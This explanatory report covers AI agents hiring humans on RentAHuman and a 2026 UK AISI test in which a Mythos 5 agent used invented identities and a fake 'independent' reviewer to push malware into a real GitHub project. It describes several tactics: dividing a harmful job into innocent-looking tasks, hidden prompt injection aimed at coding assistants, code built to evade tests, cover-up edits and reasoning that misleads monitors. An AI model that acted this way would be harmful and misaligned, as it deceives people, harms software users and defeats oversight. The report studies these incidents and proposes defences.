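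The largest class includes several jobs that were probably harmless. Seven of the twelve came from one system that asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar also count a timed delivery to a named person in Barcelona. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes that posting in full, and it shows that the agent was hiring someone to bring its own user a cold Pepsi. The coders were judging what a type of job could be used for, and the system that checked library hours could also check whether a guard is on duty, although nobody had asked it to.

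A more worrying posting asked a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person. The purpose could have been innocent, such as delivering legal papers, but the worker would have had no easy way to tell.

RentAHuman's share of abusive postings is not unusually high. Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary marketplace for human clients, involved abuse such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. The comparison is rough, partly because many of RentAHuman's postings weren't jobs. Wilkins found in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* that people were using the board to advertise themselves or complain about the website. If the 303 postings include many of these, the share of abuse among real jobs was higher.

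### What the work would cost

The study's abstract gives $25 per worker as the median price of abuse, but that figure is the median for all the postings except two joke offers of about a million dollars. Four of the six abuse classes, which account for 30 of the 35 postings in the table, had medians between $1 and $13, so a typical abusive job probably paid less than $25.

The price is per worker, so a client who offers 100 people $12 each to open accounts would spend $1,200 if every place filled. If places filled at the site's overall rate of 2.4%, the client would hire two or three people and spend about $29. A criminal could lose that amount without much harm, but this would be a poor way to get 100 accounts quickly. The impersonation job offered a single worker $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours, or $1,800 in total.

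More than 90% of postings allowed remote work. The site does let software act in the physical world, which is the study's main argument, but most of the early jobs could have gone to workers on an ordinary freelance site.

### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that RentAHuman moderated postings at the time, so they tested whether simple rules could have caught the suspicious ones. They used seven rules to detect account creation, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the site, login codes, secrecy or impersonation, many places at a low price, and mass following on social media. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, 51 of which were security-relevant.

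The count of 51 suspicious postings doesn't match the 35 in the class table, and the study contains no explanation for the other 16. About 12% of the postings were suspicious if 35 is right, or about 17% if 51 is right.

The result is also weak evidence of how the rules would perform on new postings. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the data, so they already knew which postings the rules had to catch, although they argue that this order prevents circularity. Three rules flagged exactly as many postings as the matching class contains: eight for account creation, five for social media and one for login codes. The researchers also confirmed two borderline postings as security-relevant after the rules had flagged them, and did not count obvious tests and spam as false positives.

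Rules fitted this closely to one set of data usually do worse on another, because other clients will use different words. A fairer test would run the same rules on postings from a later month. Suppose they caught 70% of 50 abusive postings and wrongly flagged 3% of 250 honest ones. The site would miss 15 abusive postings and have about 43 to review by hand, including seven or eight honest ones. The screening would still be worth doing, since one person could check 43 postings in an afternoon.

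None of the rules checks directly for phone calls, photos or visits, even though these make up the largest class. The rules must have flagged those postings because of other features, such as a low price or an outside contact, so they might miss the same job if a different client posted it.

### How dividing a job hides its purpose

A request to spy on someone would alarm most workers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who signed up as a worker, describes how an agent could avoid alarming them by dividing the job. One worker notes when the target leaves a building in the morning, a second photographs an address the target visits in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is parked somewhere at night. Each observation seems trivial, but together they show where the person lives and works and when that person is likely to be out.

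The agent doesn't have to lie to any worker. Each one gets a true description of a small task, and only the agent and whoever instructed it know how the tasks fit together. A worker who asks the client about the purpose might notice an obvious evasion, but even careful workers are unknowing intermediaries because they can't check the answer against other jobs they don't know exist.

Criminals could always divide work this way, but they had to find each helper and keep track of the results. An agent can write the separate tasks and combine the answers in minutes. Mehta and Deshkumar imagine a version in which workers phone a company with a prepared story and report what they learn. The study found no such attack, although the library calls had the same structure. The callers would be human and might sincerely believe the story, but callback verification would still work.

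Splitting a job among several workers can lower the attacker's risk of being reported, but it also makes the job more likely to fail. Suppose one worker doing the whole job would have an 80% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, while each of five workers doing part of it has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of the five reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But if each part has an 80% chance of being done properly, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An agent can hire replacements, but every new worker is another person who might report it.

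The platform can spot patterns that individual workers can't, such as one account asking three people about the same address, even if each request looks harmless. A filter that checks postings one at a time would miss this pattern, so the site also needs to compare jobs by client, place and named person. A client with several accounts would be harder to track, but shared payment details might link them. Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend limiting how fast an account can post and requiring a person to approve risky jobs.

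### Accomplices who know

The dishonest purpose of some postings was fairly plain. The impersonation job called for discretion and required the worker to represent someone else's professional profile in interviews and daily meetings. Anyone who accepted it would know they were deceiving an employer. A related posting from the same client attracted 72 applications, so a public marketplace may attract knowing accomplices as well as unknowing ones.

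Human criminals usually look for such people on underground forums, through encrypted messages or among their own contacts. This takes time, partly because neither side trusts the other. The helper may never be paid, and the recruiter may be talking to the police. Escrow reduces the helper's risk of not being paid, and an agent can contact many strangers with little effort. But a marketplace that keeps records also gives investigators evidence that a private conversation might not.

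Recruiting an employee of the target company is harder than finding someone to open an email account. Only a limited number of people have the right access, and a worker's profile won't show whether they are willing to sell it. The employee risks losing their career and going to prison, so a $60 fee is unlikely to be enough. Splitting the job into parts doesn't help much, because an employee who is asked to approve a stranger's login can usually guess why. An employee who refuses can report the offer, and the company can then warn everyone else.

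An agent could make up for a low acceptance rate by approaching more employees, just as automated callers can phone more people. None of the six classes covers employees selling access to their employer's systems, so the study gives no evidence that AI agents were recruiting insiders. A company should limit each employee's access and make it easy to report an offer without embarrassment.

### Who is responsible for the crime

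Krook, a legal researcher, examines what happens when an AI agent commits a crime through people it hires. Under the UK law he discusses, most serious offences require both an act and a guilty state of mind. Someone who unknowingly performs the act is an "innocent agent", and the law treats the person who used them as the perpetrator. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but did not convict the wife, who didn't know about the poison.

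This works well when a criminal uses an AI agent to hire an unknowing courier, because the criminal had the necessary intent. It is harder to apply when the user asked for something lawful. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company and organise meetings. If these workers don't know that the scheme is illegal, prosecutors have to look further up the chain for someone who does. But the agent isn't a legal person, the user wanted honest income and the developer didn't foresee the crime.

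Krook works through five scenarios:

| Scenario | Is the user liable? | Is the developer liable? | Is the worker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful request | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user asks for a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or deliberate ignorance |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
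| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or deliberate ignorance |
| Several agents share the work | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He counts the agent as a fourth party and concludes that somebody is clearly liable in only one of 20 outcomes. This figure overstates the gap. Five of the 20 outcomes concern the agent, which can't be guilty under current law. A crime also doesn't need four guilty parties. When a human criminal deceives a courier, convicting the criminal is enough. The unidentified user is mainly a problem for the police, since whoever ordered the crime would be liable once found.

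The gap exists in the first scenario, and it can appear in the last if the user had no criminal intent. It might shrink as agents' mistakes become better known, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would foresee. Krook cites an Alibaba agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training, although its task didn't call for it. A user who has read about such cases and still gives an unsupervised agent a payment card will find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable. But most crimes require more than ordinary carelessness, so a victim might win compensation in a civil court without anyone being convicted.

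Workers who ask no questions may still be liable, because deliberately avoiding the truth may count as a guilty state of mind, as Krook notes. Someone who poses as another person in a job interview would have a much weaker claim to innocence than someone who phones a library about its opening hours.

To close the gap, Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable, without proof of intent or negligence, where the risk is common knowledge. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards, and would hold developers strictly liable for harm that affects society as a whole. He rejects punishing the agent because its user could start another copy.

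Strict liability makes more sense for users than for workers, because users choose the agent, its budget and its tools, and so can reduce the risk. A worker with a $10 job sees one piece of the plan and can reduce the risk only by refusing jobs that look harmless. Krook himself points out that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find, which gives them a reason to pursue the worker, who knew the least about the plan.

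Requiring human approval would be another way to make someone responsible. Krook doubts that people can supervise agents that make hundreds of decisions, and JURIST points out that an agent can write instructions its operator never reviewed. But agents hire strangers much less often than they open web pages, and each hire already involves a payment, so an operator could reasonably read each job before the agent posts it. If the agent had divided a crime into innocent-looking jobs, the operator could detect it only by seeing them all together.

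### What has changed on RentAHuman

In February, workers had to connect a cryptocurrency wallet to get paid, according to Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*. By July, the site used ordinary card and bank transfers, according to JURIST. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026), a profile of the site's programming interfaces, lists card payments and a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Investigators can usually trace a card payment to a name, though the card may be stolen.

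API Evangelist also lists spending controls, limits on the number of requests and a contact for reporting security problems. Spending controls can stop an agent from using up its owner's money, but a modest budget would cover many of the suspicious jobs. The profile marks one of nine operations as needing a human's approval, but this is API Evangelist's recommendation and doesn't show that RentAHuman enforces it.

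The company has also become more conventional. It joined the Spring 2026 batch of the startup investor Y Combinator with a team of three. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, which includes the company's launch statement, describes data collection for AI and robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. RentAHuman says its number of profiles has grown from 539,000 in February to more than 787,000. If the team is still three people, they can't read many postings themselves and would need automatic screening.

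RentAHuman now tells clients to check a worker's verification before hiring. In February, workers could pay $9.99 a month for a verified badge and a higher place in the listings. Checking workers protects clients from dishonest ones, but it doesn't help a worker whose client is planning a fraud.

The site's home page doesn't mention any screening of postings, though the company may do some without saying so. The site can block some users automatically. A JURIST writer who signed up from Iran learned during registration that jobs were not available in his country.

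## An AI agent that invented people to persuade a software maintainer

An AI agent without money to hire people can still try to persuade them to help. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. One agent went onto the open internet, wrote malicious code for a real software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent had invented the identities itself, whereas in the earlier test of GPT-4 on TaskRabbit, researchers had supplied the false name.

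### How outsiders change open-source software

Anyone may read, copy and reuse open-source software. A maintainer looks after a project, often unpaid, and decides which changes go into it. GitHub is a website that hosts many such projects. An outsider who has fixed a bug can send a pull request there, which is a proposed change to the code, shown line by line. Anyone can comment on a public pull request, but only people with the right access can merge it into the project. Users then get the change in the next release.

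Strangers can propose changes, but a maintainer must approve them before they enter the code. An attacker who deceives the maintainer may therefore reach everyone who installs the software. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because the harmful code arrives through a supplier that the victims trust.

### A false reviewer for malicious code

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, published by the security company Socket. The agent ran on Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. It searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise and found two real developers who had nothing to do with it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters reporting, one developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in its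 test machine's record of internet lookups.

The agent concluded that a machine in the simulated network would automatically install the next release of myNetwork, one of the developer's projects, and that if the release contained malicious code, the agent could take over the machine. The agent was wrong, so the attack could not have solved the exercise, but it could have harmed the project's real users.

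The agent studied the developers' activity on GitHub, collected their email addresses and opened accounts under invented names, bypassing some network and sign-up restrictions in the process. It then sent a pull request containing a plausible bug fix and a hidden program for downloading more code.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also denied that its code downloaded or ran anything.

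The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as an ordinary user who had checked the code and found no malware. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a diagram from AISI's technical paper that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used its first account to thank the second for the "independent verification".

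Demir now seemed to have two people against him. He told Reuters that he had not realised they were AI agents and that he had begun to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Anthropic's Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. In Gooding's account, Demir ran an isolated test before the public warning, so he may have tested the code more than once.

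Meanwhile, the agent privately emailed both developers under invented names and sent five file transfers. Two contained malicious code, and the agent used the other three to urge the maintainer to merge and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers. According to SC Media, some of the messages were meant to infect the developers' computers and capture a GitHub login. With that login, the agent could have merged the code itself despite the maintainer's refusal.

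The agent also tried to deceive other AI systems. Many developers use coding assistants that read bug reports and run commands. Using a technique known as prompt injection, the agent put an instruction for these assistants in a bug report, hidden from anyone viewing the page. It also claimed, in a fake automated message left for the next AI agent, that the pull request had already been approved.

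After Demir exposed the malware, the agent edited its earlier posts and described the harmful code as an accidental leftover from private testing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent quietly added a new version while claiming to have fixed the mistake. AISI adds that the agent considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer closed the pull request because it contained malware.

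### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two versions of the exercise. In ten of those runs, it found a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond what the exercise allowed, which it calls unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
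| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Anthropic also reports the figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 in its own assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Some agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub that agents in later runs found and used, so one run that went wrong could make another more likely to go wrong. Calculations that treat the runs as independent therefore overstate how much we can learn from 43 runs. By those calculations, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 11% to 35%, and a difference as large as the one between it and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

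The other five models had no incidents in their 44 runs, but this is weaker evidence of good behavior than it looks. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model with a 20% chance of misbehaving in each run would have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

The two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were less serious. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes them as the use of real accounts or services outside the permitted range. OpenAI indicated that neither involved social engineering, according to CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, so the attempts to deceive people seem to have come only from Mythos 5.

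One Mythos 5 run planted malicious code where Dependabot, a GitHub service that looks for outdated software components, would process it. According to Gooding, the code ran in at least 53 containers, which are closed-off environments for running programs. GitHub operated these containers for Dependabot, so 53 is not the number of repositories, where projects' code is stored, or of organisations that the agent broke into. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped from the containers or compromised GitHub's own systems. GitHub later suspended the agent's account, and the agent appealed against the suspension while posing as a human.

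The percentages in the table come from long hacking tasks with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Most users ask for something shorter and lawful and have the filters on, so Mythos 5 would probably deceive people far less often in ordinary use. Even a much lower rate could matter, because people give agents many more tasks than AISI did. A rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten cases of deception in a million tasks.

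### Why the agent turned to deception

AISI wanted to know what a capable human attacker could do with these models. It gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking activity. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

He is right that the agent could not have contacted anybody without the internet. But AISI allowed internet access throughout the exercise, and 112 of the 122 runs produced no unsanctioned action. Internet access therefore explains how the attack was possible better than why one agent invented a reviewer. Switching off a classifier also doesn't undo a model's training, which is supposed to discourage deception even without a filter.

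A mistake in the instructions may have contributed more. SC Media reports that AISI gave agents on the harder version of the exercise the prompt for the easier one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this prompt ruled out the machine through which the agent was supposed to enter the network, so the task seemed to have no permitted solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" methods. However, agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The mistake therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have made the behaviour more frequent or more extreme.

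Nobody had forbidden the agents to deceive people either. According to the technical paper, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Human security testers usually agree in advance on whom they may contact. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models whose training was meant to make them behave acceptably.

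The task also limits what the incident can show. AISI calls the deception unprompted, and nobody told the agent to lie, but AISI had told it to attack a network, and attackers routinely lie to people. An agent that invented colleagues while organising somebody's calendar would be stranger and more worrying. Still, the hacking task doesn't excuse the behaviour, because a human tester would probably have understood that the job did not include infecting a stranger's project.

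In August, AISI could not determine whether the agent thought it was dealing with real people. At one point in the transcripts, according to the newsletter LobsterBlog, the agent reasoned that GitHub seemed more likely to be "genuinely real". At other points it apparently believed it was still inside the test. Better information might have stopped the agent if it had made the serious error of taking the maintainer for a character in the exercise, but would not have helped if it knew he was real.

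### What the October tests added

AISI and Anthropic published follow-up analyses on 23 October. They worked separately but shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so the analyses are not completely independent. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI followed up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks the software around it periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person, that he had nothing to do with the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

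In some trials they then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program making up realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack, it said more often than not, after about four pieces of added information, that the attack would be harmful and was outside the exercise. But when they let it continue, it carried on with the attack in every trial, even with all 16 pieces.

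A direct order worked much better. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 trials (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%). The lack of such a ban in July may therefore have mattered a great deal. But AISI could not have relied on a ban alone, since the model sometimes ignored this one. An instruction from the user at the start of the task might carry more weight than one in a summary, but this experiment did not test that.

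The researchers also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was not real. In some answers, Mythos 5 inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for Claude. A human developer who uses Claude as an assistant would have the same file, so the file is not evidence either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches a conclusion that lets it continue with its plan. Many attacks included no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems at all. Such reasoning appeared in between 11% and 57%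 of attacks, depending on the model.

The maintainer in the experiment was simulated and the added information was false, so a model that suspected this was right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. Some of Mythos 5's attacks might also reflect justified doubt that its surroundings were real. That doubt wouldn't explain why its arguments were so poor, or why it gave a different answer when asked.

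Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not tried to deceive anybody in July. Because the models took over a task in which Mythos 5 had already prepared the attack, the results don't measure how often they would start one themselves.

Anthropic's replays suggest a larger difference between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs replayed from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI's results may differ because the two teams started their replays at different points. The 83% is much higher than the 21% of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions in July because it covers only what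 the agent did after reaching that point.

The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. Its training may have succeeded, but it also reasoned more often that somebody might be testing its behaviour, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues believe this accounts for part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from training. A test that the model doesn't recognise as one would help settle this, but such tests are getting harder to build.

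The excuses also create a problem for monitoring. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Yet Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in an earlier incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can be misled much as a person can. It would be safer to flag the action itself, such as opening a second account on a public website, whatever reason the agent gives.

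An outside review was still to come in October. AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, which evaluates AI agents and investigates incidents. METR also agreed to investigate several breaches by Claude models in other tests, but Anthropic says its own assessment of those breaches does not cover the AISI case.

### How close the attack came

AISI concludes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The myNetwork case mostly supports this. Demir had no duty to look at the pull request, and the false reviewer made him doubt a correct judgement. If the maintainer had believed the agent, he could have merged the code himself.

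The only technical barrier was the isolated environment in which Demir tested the code. The agent briefly gained control of that environment during the test, but it found no passwords there and did not get out. On his ordinary computer, the same test could have given the agent access to his files and accounts. This protection also depended on Demir's caution, because it was there only by his choice.

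One failed attempt isn't enough to show how close the agent came to succeeding. Without Demir's warning, the maintainer might still have rejected the code, or he might have merged it the same evening. Even if this attempt was fairly far from succeeding, another might succeed if agents tried often, just as a caller who phones more people is more likely to deceive one of them. Gooding worries that agents could repeat the method across many projects whose maintainers are already short of time.

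A maintainer can read all the code in a pull request, so he can judge it without deciding whether its author is honest, or even human. Most other checks on strangers lack this advantage. An accounts clerk, for example, can't check a caller's claim to work in IT without contacting someone else. Passing a project's automated tests would have proved little, however, because one version of the agent's hidden code was designed not to run during them.

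Maintainers should give almost no weight to endorsements from unknown accounts, because one attacker may control all of the accounts, as at Fideuram. A long record of accepted work on other projects is better evidence than a friendly comment, although an attacker can build such a record or steal an account that has one.

A project can also require a second maintainer to approve every change before anyone can merge it. The false reviewer's comment would not have counted as approval, because the account had no authority over the project. The rule would also have made a single stolen login less useful, but it can't help the many small projects that have only one maintainer. Those projects could instead wait a few days between merging a stranger's code and releasing it, which would give people like Demir more time to examine it.

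### What AISI changed

AISI's security team noticed the unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. The team found it through general monitoring, which could flag an agent's actions afterwards but not block them as they happened. Within an hour, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It suspended its staff's access to four models, reviewed 212,840 messages from the 122 runs, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

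AISI then announced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. It also said its staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* makes the stronger claim that AISI decided to run future evaluations without internet access.

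SC Media reports that AISI also thinks clearer prompts, including ones that discourage deceiving real people, could help. The October trials support this, but three attacks occurred despite the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK". This suggests that the network controls matter more, because blocking an agent's access to GitHub prevents it from deceiving people there, whatever it believes about them.

A company whose coding agents need GitHub for their daily work could let them read public projects freely, but require an employee's approval before they create an account or send a comment or message to an outsider. As with the divided jobs on RentAHuman, the employee would need to see an agent's recent messages together, because the false reviewer's comment looked harmless on its own.
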